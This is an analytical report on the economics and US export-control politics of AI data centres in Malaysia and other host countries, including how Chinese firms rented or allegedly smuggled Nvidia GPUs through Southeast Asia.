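Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35 per cent of all the investment it approved. Most of that money will leave the country to pay for imported servers, cooling equipment and generators. AMRO estimates that only about 30 per cent of the value added by construction spending stays in Malaysia, largely with builders and makers of cement, steel and glass. On that estimate, about 37 billion ringgit would stay if the companies spend everything they have announced.

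Data centres create few permanent jobs. A typical one employs 30 to 50 people, though a large one may employ 200. The 123.5 billion ringgit covers 86 projects, so at the typical rate it would create between 2,600 and 4,300 permanent jobs, at a cost of at least 29 million ringgit ($7 million) per job. Construction employs many more people for a few years, and outside firms get maintenance work afterwards. Skilled staff are also hard to find, partly because nearby Singapore pays more.

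The economics improve for Malaysia once a data centre opens. About 70 per cent of the value added by its running costs stays in the country, mainly as rent and electricity payments. But running costs are small compared with an AI data centre's revenue. At late-November 2026 prices, electricity took about 2.5 per cent of the price of renting a B300 chip. The data centre's landlord gets more than that but is often foreign. The rest goes to the chip's owner, and the tax breaks reduce Malaysia's share of the profit.

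*What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, cites central bank figures for the second quarter of 2026 in which services grew 5.9 per cent and construction 6.5 per cent, both partly because of data centres. The figures do not show how much of the growth data centres caused.

Hosting GPUs does not give Malaysians access to them. AMRO's list of conditions for tax breaks includes using local staff and suppliers, but not reserving computing power for local users. The state of Selangor, near Kuala Lumpur, wants 30 per cent local content in its projects, but this also refers to suppliers. A Malaysian startup that wants a cluster in Johor has to outbid ByteDance or Microsoft for it, just as it would for a cluster in Texas. YTL could favour local customers, but it too has reasons to rent to whoever pays most.

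Malaysia's best case is a data centre that runs at full power and pays rent and electricity bills for many years. The worst case is one that stands half empty after the country has built the power lines for it. That risk grew in November 2026, when bankers said possible US restrictions had stopped about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

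### Malaysia's own rules on AI chips

Malaysia controls exports of sensitive goods under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which aims to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In June 2025 the act did not control AI servers, so a company could legally bring them into Malaysia and send them on to another country without a Malaysian permit.

That changed on 14 July 2025, when the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting US-made high-performance AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit and have to give the authorities at least 30 days' notice (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips*, 2025). The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in the act, which covers goods that are not on the official control list.

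The legal text does not quite match the announcement. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that exporters must give notice only if they know or believe that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, someone shipping GPUs to a Chinese chatbot company would have nothing to report. But the text is broader than the announcement in that it covers advanced AI chips from any country. The firm could not say whether the ministry would insist on notice in every case.

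An individual who deliberately breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit, and a company faces a fine of up to 20 million. Even an unintentional breach can bring half of that. But 20 million ringgit is only about $4.9 million, which is what it costs to put roughly 50 B300s into service. A large smuggler might treat the fine as a business expense, so the threat of prison is probably the better deterrent.

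In 2025 the ministry said it was considering adding AI chips to the official control list, which would remove the need to rely on the catch-all clause. It had apparently not done so by July 2026, when Malaysia's notice to the World Trade Organization (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026) still described the chips as "unlisted" goods.

The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. As The Star noted, it does not stop a Chinese-owned data centre from importing Nvidia chips and using them in Johor. It also does not stop a Chinese customer from renting them there.

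This gap came up on 12 November 2026, when reporters asked Johari about allegations that Speedmatrix had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. If the company had bought the GPUs for its own data centres, the minister replied, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". The government had no plans to investigate, but according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips. Companies applying to build data centres would have to disclose the site's operator, its location and the number of GPUs they are bringing in. That would give Malaysia a record of its AI capacity, which outsiders can currently only estimate. It would not identify who uses the GPUs unless the law also covered operators' customers.

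The government's tone changed within days. By 18 November it was looking into alleged re-exports and preparing to notify all 117 approved projects about the new US rule, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, its Singaporean parent Megaspeed and five related companies, Malaysia's investment agency was told on 24 November to advise data centres not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

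## How do the other host countries differ?

Malaysia supplies land, power and permits, and foreign companies provide most of the rest. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, state-backed companies build the data centres and buy many of the chips themselves. Their plans are far larger than anything in Johor, but very little of the new capacity was running in early December 2026. Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are more like Malaysia, and since 19 November these four countries and Malaysia have come under the same US licence requirement.

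### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025. G42 leads the consortium behind it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42, an Abu Dhabi company, the UAE's "national AI champion". G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is building the first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. Its partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

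The project is running late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, said the first 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. A year later Khazna had finished the two buildings but was only starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At that point 4 per cent of the planned campus had been built, and none of it was in use.

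Epoch expects the full gigawatt to be ready around January 2028, which now looks too early. The first two buildings took about 18 months, and Khazna is still preparing for the next phase. If the remaining eight buildings start in early 2027 and take just as long, they will be ready in mid-2028.

Epoch estimates that the first 200 megawatts of the planned US-UAE AI campus will hold 253,000 H100e. That is equivalent to about 100,000 GPUs of the B300's generation, and less than half Epoch's estimate for DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor. The UAE's embassy in Washington says a first batch of advanced chips has arrived, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

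G42 wants American companies to take the other four gigawatts too. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, one of its executives described "deep discussions" with US hyperscalers. Microsoft is already adding 200 megawatts in the UAE through Khazna, and Amazon has a $1 billion cloud project with the telecoms company e&, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that Khazna is also about to hand over a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

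The UAE's existing data centres are small by comparison. Chambers cites an estimate that they used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 2 per cent of the country's electricity. That is an average of roughly 340 megawatts. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The plan is to supply it with nuclear, solar and gas power.

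War is a more immediate problem than electricity. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Their services were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed it beside an air base used by American aircraft. According to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), six unnamed people then told Reuters that the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with a network of smaller sites, some underground and surrounded by air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan.

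Khazna has since finished the first two buildings, so any change will mainly affect later phases. Smaller sites would make it harder and more expensive to train one model on all of the UAE's chips at once.

### Who may receive chips in the UAE?

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not specify. Since 10 July 2026 the UAE has had much easier terms, set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A company there still needs a US licence to receive advanced chips unless it is on an approved list.

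| Recipient in the UAE | Terms since July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed, or the company can apply to join the list |

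The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, has set an unusual deadline for G42, the UAE's main AI company, and Core42. If they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to keep the approval that gives them easy access to American chips.

The list favours hyperscalers and large AI developers over neoclouds. CoreWeave is not on it, so it would have to join the list or get a licence before installing its own chips in Abu Dhabi. The US government promises to decide on applications to join the list within 30 days.

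The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, whereas Epoch mentions earlier reports of a limit of about 100,000 a year for G42, Oracle or both. Under that limit, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have used up a year's supply. The rule relies on approving the companies that receive and use the chips, and does not list any security measures that the data centres must take. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion.

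Approved recipients are still subject to US controls on how they use the chips. Since November, data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence under these controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). G42 therefore appears to need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer, even though it can import the GPUs without one.

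### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The state oil company Aramco also has a 49 per cent stake, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Its known projects are much smaller or at an early stage.

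| Project | Planned size | Stage in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chips with Cisco networks | no figure | Running, for customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad |
| Expansion with Nvidia | up to 84 MW | First chips due in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1,500 MW | Construction started on 100 MW |
| Al-Saad data centre, Riyadh | 100 MW, perhaps 200 MW later | Humain was looking for a contractor |

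The first row comes from a company announcement in TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes the Nvidia expansion, and the other rows come from MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) and *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Even if all 84 megawatts of Nvidia chips arrive on time, they will cover less than 2 per cent of Humain's 6-gigawatt plan.

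Humain's first big customers are foreign. An unnamed US company will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026). *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Nebius is the first customer at Humain's campus in Neom, the development that includes Oxagon. Nebius's own customers may be in other countries. Amazon expected to open a Saudi cloud region in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026).

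In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies, $293 million of this is for GPUs with a combined load of about 25 megawatts, and $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 gigawatt. Nexithon interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips, but it may just reflect how cheap the connections are, at about $0.4 million per megawatt. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that a complete AI data centre costs about $50 million per megawatt. The GPU loan provides only about $12 million per megawatt, so Humain probably has to find much of the money for the chips elsewhere.

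Saudi Arabia has not received the UAE's special treatment. It remains in a country group for which BIS requires a licence, so Humain depends on permissions like the one from November 2025. The Nvidia expansion involves about 27,000 GPUs, fewer than the 35,000 the permission allowed. However, some will be Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, each of which could count as more than one GB300.

### Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

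According to its government, Singapore had more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centres in 2024, more than Johor had in mid-2026. The operators are hyperscalers, foreign landlords such as Equinix, and local companies such as Singtel and Keppel, and most of the electricity comes from gas. Much of the capacity serves banks, ordinary cloud customers and regional technology firms. The government still limits new capacity, so Singapore is a poor place for a huge training cluster.

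Singapore is a much better place for a head office. DayOne and Princeton Digital, two of Johor's biggest builders, are based there, as is Megaspeed, the parent of the blacklisted Speedmatrix. Some of the profit from Malaysian data centres therefore goes to companies based in Singapore, though their shareholders may be anywhere.

Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil each had about a gigawatt of data centres or less in 2025, and only a small part of that was for AI. Indonesia's are mainly around Jakarta, with a newer group on Batam, an island near Singapore that offers some of Johor's advantages. The telecoms companies Telkom and Indosat are major operators, and Indosat also rents out Nvidia GPUs. Most of the country's electricity comes from coal, which is a problem for customers with climate targets.

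Thailand, where most electricity comes from gas, has attracted large Chinese companies. In 2026 it approved an 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion) project to add servers for TikTok, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). At $50 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 500 megawatts of AI capacity, but many of the servers will store and deliver videos instead. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also offer AI services from Thai data centres.

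Brazil has the cleanest electricity of the four, mostly from hydropower, wind and solar. Ascenty, Scala and Equinix are among the main landlords, with most sites around São Paulo. In December 2025, TikTok announced a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, with wind farms to power it.

All four countries now face the same US terms as Malaysia. Anyone shipping advanced chips to any of them needs a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Microsoft can therefore expand in Jakarta more easily than Indosat can. Exporters using this exemption must report their shipments. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had temporarily stopped server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand,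 a list that did not include Brazil.

### What do hosts gain besides rent?

Brazil has come closest to making operators set aside some computing power for local users. In September 2025 its government issued a package of tax breaks called Redata, which required data centres to offer at least 10 per cent of their capacity to the domestic market. The measure was provisional and lapses unless Congress turns it into law, so it is better evidence of what the government wants than of what Brazilians have received.

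The Gulf states can get a similar result through ownership. Humain could reserve for Saudi companies the 34 megawatts that its US customer is not taking, and UAE government agencies can buy chips without a licence. But both countries also hope to sell abroad, and capacity rented to a foreign company such as OpenAI is not available to local users such as hospitals. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business in EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and Al-Eqtisadiah describes the projects as central to plans for growth beyond oil and gas.

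The Gulf states also keep more of the income than Malaysia does when G42 or Humain owns the GPUs, because much of the rent then goes to a state-backed company. But they would also lose far more than Malaysia if rental prices collapsed or a missile hit the data centre.

Hosting data centres does not seem to give a country much bargaining power with the United States. Johor state in Malaysia alone had 1,110 megawatts running when none of the UAE's new campus was in service, yet the United States relaxed its rules for the UAE and tightened them for Malaysia. In the July rule, the United States justified the UAE's treatment mainly by citing its help against Iran, the two countries' defence partnership and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

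It is also unclear what the United States received in return for relaxing the controls, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). The commitment to make G42 a US company could be a substantial concession, but G42 has until April to carry it out and can apply for approval even if it does not.

Southeast Asian governments have less to offer the United States and are more exposed to its penalties. The November rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. For an exporting country such as Thailand, US tariffs or import bans could easily cost more than its data centres earn.

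### Three kinds of host

| Host | Main owners of data centres | Main or expected users | Main power sources | What the government wants | US terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42's Khazna, hyperscalers | OpenAI, Microsoft | Gas, nuclear, solar | AI exports, growth beyond oil | No licence for listed recipients |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain and partners | Nebius, a US company, local firms | Gas and oil | Growth beyond oil | Licence |
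| Singapore | Local and foreign landlords, hyperscalers | Cloud customers, banks, technology firms | Gas | High-value use of scarce power | Licence, except for US companies |
| Indonesia | Telecoms companies, foreign landlords | Local businesses, cloud companies | Coal | Investment, local AI services | Licence, except for US companies |
| Thailand | Chinese and other foreign companies | TikTok, customers of Chinese clouds | Gas | Foreign investment | Licence, except for US companies |
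| Brazil | Private landlords | Local businesses, cloud companies, TikTok | Hydropower, wind, solar | Investment, some capacity for Brazilians | Licence, except for US companies |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia invest public money in chips as well as buildings, depend on a few large American customers and negotiate directly with Washington for supplies. The UAE has done better in those negotiations, but neither country has yet shown that it can run data centres on the scale it has announced.

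Malaysia and Thailand are landlord countries, where the government attracts private investors and has little control over who uses the chips. Many of their customers are Chinese, so both countries are especially vulnerable to the new US rule. Indonesia and Brazil fit this group less neatly, because local telecoms companies matter more in Indonesia, while Brazil has tried to reserve capacity for its own users.

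Singapore is mainly a business hub for data centres in other countries. It cannot host many more large clusters, but companies based there will continue to finance, build and rent out capacity elsewhere in the region.

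## How have Chinese companies rented chips they may not buy?

Chinese companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best GPUs, but until November 2026 they could usually rent the same chips in another country. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly did this on a large scale in Southeast Asia, and smaller firms did it too.

Smuggling differs from renting because the chips themselves enter China, in breach of US export controls. News reports often mix the two, partly because some of the same suppliers and customers appear in both.

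### The INF Tech deal in Jakarta

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced the chips in a fairly small rental from their maker to their user. The table is based on Tom's Hardware's summary of that investigation, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

| Company | Based in | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | California | Sold the chips to Aivres |
| Aivres | California | Built the servers, found the customer and sold 32 GB200 racks |
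| Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison | Indonesia | Bought the racks for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta |
| INF Tech | Shanghai | Signed a contract with Indosat to use them |

Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, so the 32 racks gave INF Tech access to 2,304 GPUs. Indosat paid about $3.1 million per rack, or $43,000 per GPU, not counting the cost of the building.

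Aivres lined up INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the servers, which made the purchase much safer for Indosat. The technology site Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024, but the servers were in place only by October 2025, so the earlier date may be when Indosat placed the order. Long contracts signed in 2025 brought in roughly $2.20 to $3.10 per GPU-hour. At those prices, a fully rented cluster of this size would earn $44–63 million a year, enough to recover the price of the servers in about two years, not counting running costs.

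INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is an American citizen born in China who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. People from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, although INF Tech alone signed the contract. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers go through the same checks, adding, "If it clears all the regulations, we support it."

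Export-control lawyers told the Journal that the deal was lawful, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Nvidia could supply Aivres because it is an American company, and US rules at the time let Aivres sell the racks to Indosat, an Indonesian phone company. INF Tech never imported a chip. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan were not on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist.

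This argument depends on where the servers are. Tom's Hardware places them at Indosat's site in Jakarta. PC Gamer writes that they reached "Chinese shores", which would make the deal look like smuggling, but that wording is probably a mistake, since the lawyers would hardly have approved an unlicensed shipment to China.

### Who owns Aivres?

Aivres is the most controversial company in the chain because of its links to Inspur, a Chinese technology group. PC Gamer reports that Inspur owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military.

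A New York Times investigation in September 2026 described a closer relationship. According to Eastern Mirror's summary, Inspur renamed its Californian operations Aivres after the blacklisting, and Aivres kept the same offices and staff. Asia Times calls Aivres Inspur's American subsidiary, which normally means that Inspur controls it. A one-third stake may or may not give control, and Aivres does not publish its ownership structure, so outsiders cannot easily tell which description is right. Aivres itself was not on the Entity List. It did not respond to the Journal's questions.

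The Indosat sale was a small part of Aivres's business. According to the Times, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was for computers with Blackwell chips. At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion would buy about 69,000 of these chips, 30 times as many as INF Tech rented.

The Times based these figures on trade records, which are good evidence that the servers went to Southeast Asia but cannot show what happened to them next. Asia Times reports that they ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, while Eastern Mirror describes them as "diverted". The first fits a lawful rental in Malaysia, but the second suggests that someone moved the servers or broke the terms of sale. Any of the recorded shipments could have ended either way, so the value of Aivres's exports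 does not measure smuggling.

### Carrying the data to the chips

A Chinese customer also has to get its training data to the rented GPUs. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their luggage. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025). Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. If each server had eight GPUs, a common number, the company would have rented about 2,400, nearly the same number as INF Tech.

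The engineers chose hard drives because sending that much data over the internet could take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits per second, but about a week at one gigabit per second. A large company with a fast private link would not need to carry the data by plane.

The company's staff in China spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because big changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country. The engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. This output was hundreds of times smaller than the input, so even the slow connection could have carried it in a day or so.

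This case is less clearly lawful than the INF Tech deal. Huang and Lin note that several intermediaries usually stand between a Chinese user and Nvidia, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has broken US rules. The developer had first rented from the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors tightened checks on who used their chips, the data centre asked the developer to rent through a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. That motive doesn't prove a crime, but it suggests they were unsure how the arrangement would be judged.

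Malaysia's government said it was checking the story, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Neither Malaysia's trade ministry nor the US Commerce Department had responded to the Journal.

People in the industry told Huang and Lin that smuggling had become harder in early 2025, partly because of US pressure, and that this was pushing Chinese companies to rent abroad. Enforcement therefore seems to have changed both how Chinese developers got compute and how much they got. Malaysian investors also saw an opportunity. Adam Ooi, a director of a firm that manages a family's wealth, put $5 million into a fund that leases out AI servers. He recalled being advised to "move fast before the rules tighten up". The fund's manager found customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia.

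### Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

China's largest technology companies rented far more than INF Tech did. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in data centres that foreign companies owned in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot's summary, the shift had been under way since April, when the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025) quotes a data-centre operator in Singapore who called the region "an obvious choice" and the business "all legally compliant".

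The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people for this account, and the operator had an interest in describing the business as lawful. But later reports about specific suppliers support the general claim. In the most detailed, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance and a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud planned to install about 500 systems with roughly 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani would buy the servers from Aivres, which also supplied Indosat. ByteDance wanted to use them for AI research and development outside China, to meet growing global demand.

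| | INF Tech | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Indonesia | Malaysia |
| Owner of the servers | Indosat | Aolani Cloud |
| Server maker | Aivres | Aivres |
| GPUs | 2,304 | about 36,000 |
| Cost of the hardware | about $100 million | possibly over $2.5 billion |
| Cost per GPU | about $43,000 | about $69,000 |
| Rough power, at 2 kilowatts per GPU | 4.6 MW | 72 MW |

The 500 systems would have 72 GPUs each, so they are probably racks like the ones Indosat bought. The higher cost per GPU might reflect extra networking equipment or the shortage of early 2026.

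At Epoch AI's conversion rate for this generation of chips, 36,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s. Chinese companies had lawfully bought a little over a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so this project would equal about 9 per cent of that total.

However, the project was still only a plan. Aolani's spokesman said the company was operating about $100 million of hardware, so the project would be about 25 times the size of its existing business. A company that small could hardly finance the purchase without a very strong customer contract.

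There is less detail about Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on a call in November 2026 that the new US restrictions would limit Chinese companies' supply of advanced computing power and slow their next AI models. Executives do not usually volunteer bad news to investors, so Lau's remark is fairly good evidence that the restrictions affect compute that Chinese developers care about. It does not show how much Tencent was renting or from whom.

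Some Chinese companies apparently bought chips abroad instead of renting them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said in May 2026 that a loophole had let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without a licence. He thought they had done so "very likely at scale", according to The Jakarta Post (2026). New US guidance at the end of that month aimed to stop such shipments, but it did not require data centres to switch off the chips they already had or stop maintaining the servers.

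When a Chinese group buys GPUs through a subsidiary, it controls the equipment itself, so no independent operator can close its account. To an outsider, the purchase looks much like rental, since the GPUs stay in Malaysia and engineers in China can use them.

### How many data centres serve China?

The broadest count, a New York Times analysis published in December 2026, covered 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. It found that companies with Chinese customers or partial Chinese ownership had built at least 29 of them, or 34 per cent. The reporters combined investment filings, trade records and data from industry researchers, according to Faisal.

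This method is good at finding documented links, such as a Chinese company's shares in a data-centre operator, which may appear in a filing. If a Chinese customer rents GPUs through two intermediaries, there may be no public record, so "at least" is the right wording. The count can also be too high, because a site whose builder has a minority Chinese shareholder would qualify even if all its users were American.

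The 34 per cent is a share of data centres, not of GPUs. Epoch estimates that DayOne's campus in Johor has 473 megawatts of IT power, while another large site might have a tenth of that. If the 29 China-linked centres are bigger than average, they have more than 34 per cent of the region's compute.

Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, goes further than the Times, writing that Chinese firms dominate the region's market for rented compute. Both could be right, because American hyperscalers build many data centres for their own clouds. Chinese customers could therefore account for most of the rental business without being linked to most of the buildings.

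The Times also found that by the end of September 2026, American banks, hedge funds and pension managers had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply or operate data centres in the region. Madata (2026), a Greek news site, adds that nearly half of the China-linked projects had received some American money and that more than 300 financial firms were involved. The true total may be much higher, because many private deals do not have to be disclosed.

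Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped set up in 2017, opened a data centre in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022. In 2025 Bridge raised about $2.8 billion from international banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup. Its backers also include California's pension fund for public employees, whose money has helped pay for the building ByteDance uses.

The Times acknowledges that such investments were legal. The $7.5 billion was invested in companies that may have many other customers and sites, so not all of it should be counted as spending on Chinese AI. It is also modest compared with the total of about $50 billion that SemiAnalysis estimates data centres in the region have attracted from abroad. The two figures may not measure the same kind of investment, but they suggest that American investors were not the main source of money.

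Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of revenue from China in the six months to late July 2026, or 7 per cent of its total, according to *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026), another Wall Street Journal investigation. That figure alone does not show where the chips were. Sales billed to Singapore, which at one point made up nearly a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, do not show this either, because an invoice can go to one country and the servers to another.

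### Why did the United States allow it?

US officials knew about this gap for years. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that remote access by Chinese companies had been a constant concern. In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many American chips each country could buy. The rule would also have required large foreign buyers to accept security conditions, which could have included a ban on Chinese users.

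The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, calling it an unnecessary burden on American companies, and instead issued guidance warning companies to take steps against the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. Kendler complained, according to PC Gamer's account of the INF Tech deal, that this left companies to do the checking themselves. Nvidia said its compliance staff vet partners before it ships to them. In the INF Tech case, however, they would have had to check two companies beyond Nvidia's direct buyer to find the Chinese user.

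Nvidia argued that the United States is safer if the world's cloud services run on American equipment rather than a foreign competitor's. It also said the Biden-era controls had sent business to foreign rivals. The argument has some merit, because a Chinese developer that can rent Blackwell chips in Jakarta has less reason to settle for Huawei's. But Nvidia profits from the sales, and a company as short of compute as ByteDance might well use both companies' chips.

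Critics' main concern about INF Tech, according to Tom's Hardware, is that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate, whether or not it works with the military today. The Times says Alibaba co-founded an AI laboratory with links to the Chinese military, where researchers have reportedly worked on automating cyberattacks and simulating war games. This does not show that Alibaba used rented GPUs for such work.

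Rental has one advantage for the United States over letting China import the chips. The US government can press a foreign operator to cut off a customer, as its November 2026 rule tries to do, whereas a GPU in Shanghai would keep running. But a cutoff only prevents future use, and no later change in US rules could recover the model that the four engineers had already taken home from Malaysia.

### Alleged smuggling and Megaspeed

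Smuggling is a separate offence, but the rental business may have made it easier. Emont and colleagues describe Southeast Asia's data centres as both a source of compute for Chinese companies and a cover for alleged smuggling. A company that rents out GPUs in Malaysia has a good reason to order thousands, so a supplier may not notice if some later go elsewhere.

| | Rental abroad | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
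| Where the GPUs run | Outside China | In mainland China |
| What reaches China | Results and finished models | The hardware |
| Can the operator cut off access? | Yes | The foreign seller cannot |
| Legal position before November 2026 | Lawyers considered the INF Tech deal lawful | A breach of US export controls |

Megaspeed, the blacklisted parent of Speedmatrix, best illustrates the confusion. It bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips over several years, and Alibaba was its main customer and financial backer, according to the Times' findings as reported by Faisal. If those chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them remotely, Megaspeed did for Alibaba what Indosat did for INF Tech, on a larger scale. The serious allegations are about who was behind the company and whether restricted chips ended up in China.

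In the TIME article *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) uses corporate records to link Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through a complicated network of companies. Such records are harder to dispute than anonymous claims. But past state investment is common among Chinese technology companies and does not prove that the state controlled Megaspeed or that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

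Other reports allege links between Megaspeed and Chinese intelligence. Emont and colleagues describe an executive at one of Nvidia's Asian partners as a "possible" intelligence asset. The allegation is unproven, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes it. Nvidia removed Megaspeed from its partner network in November.

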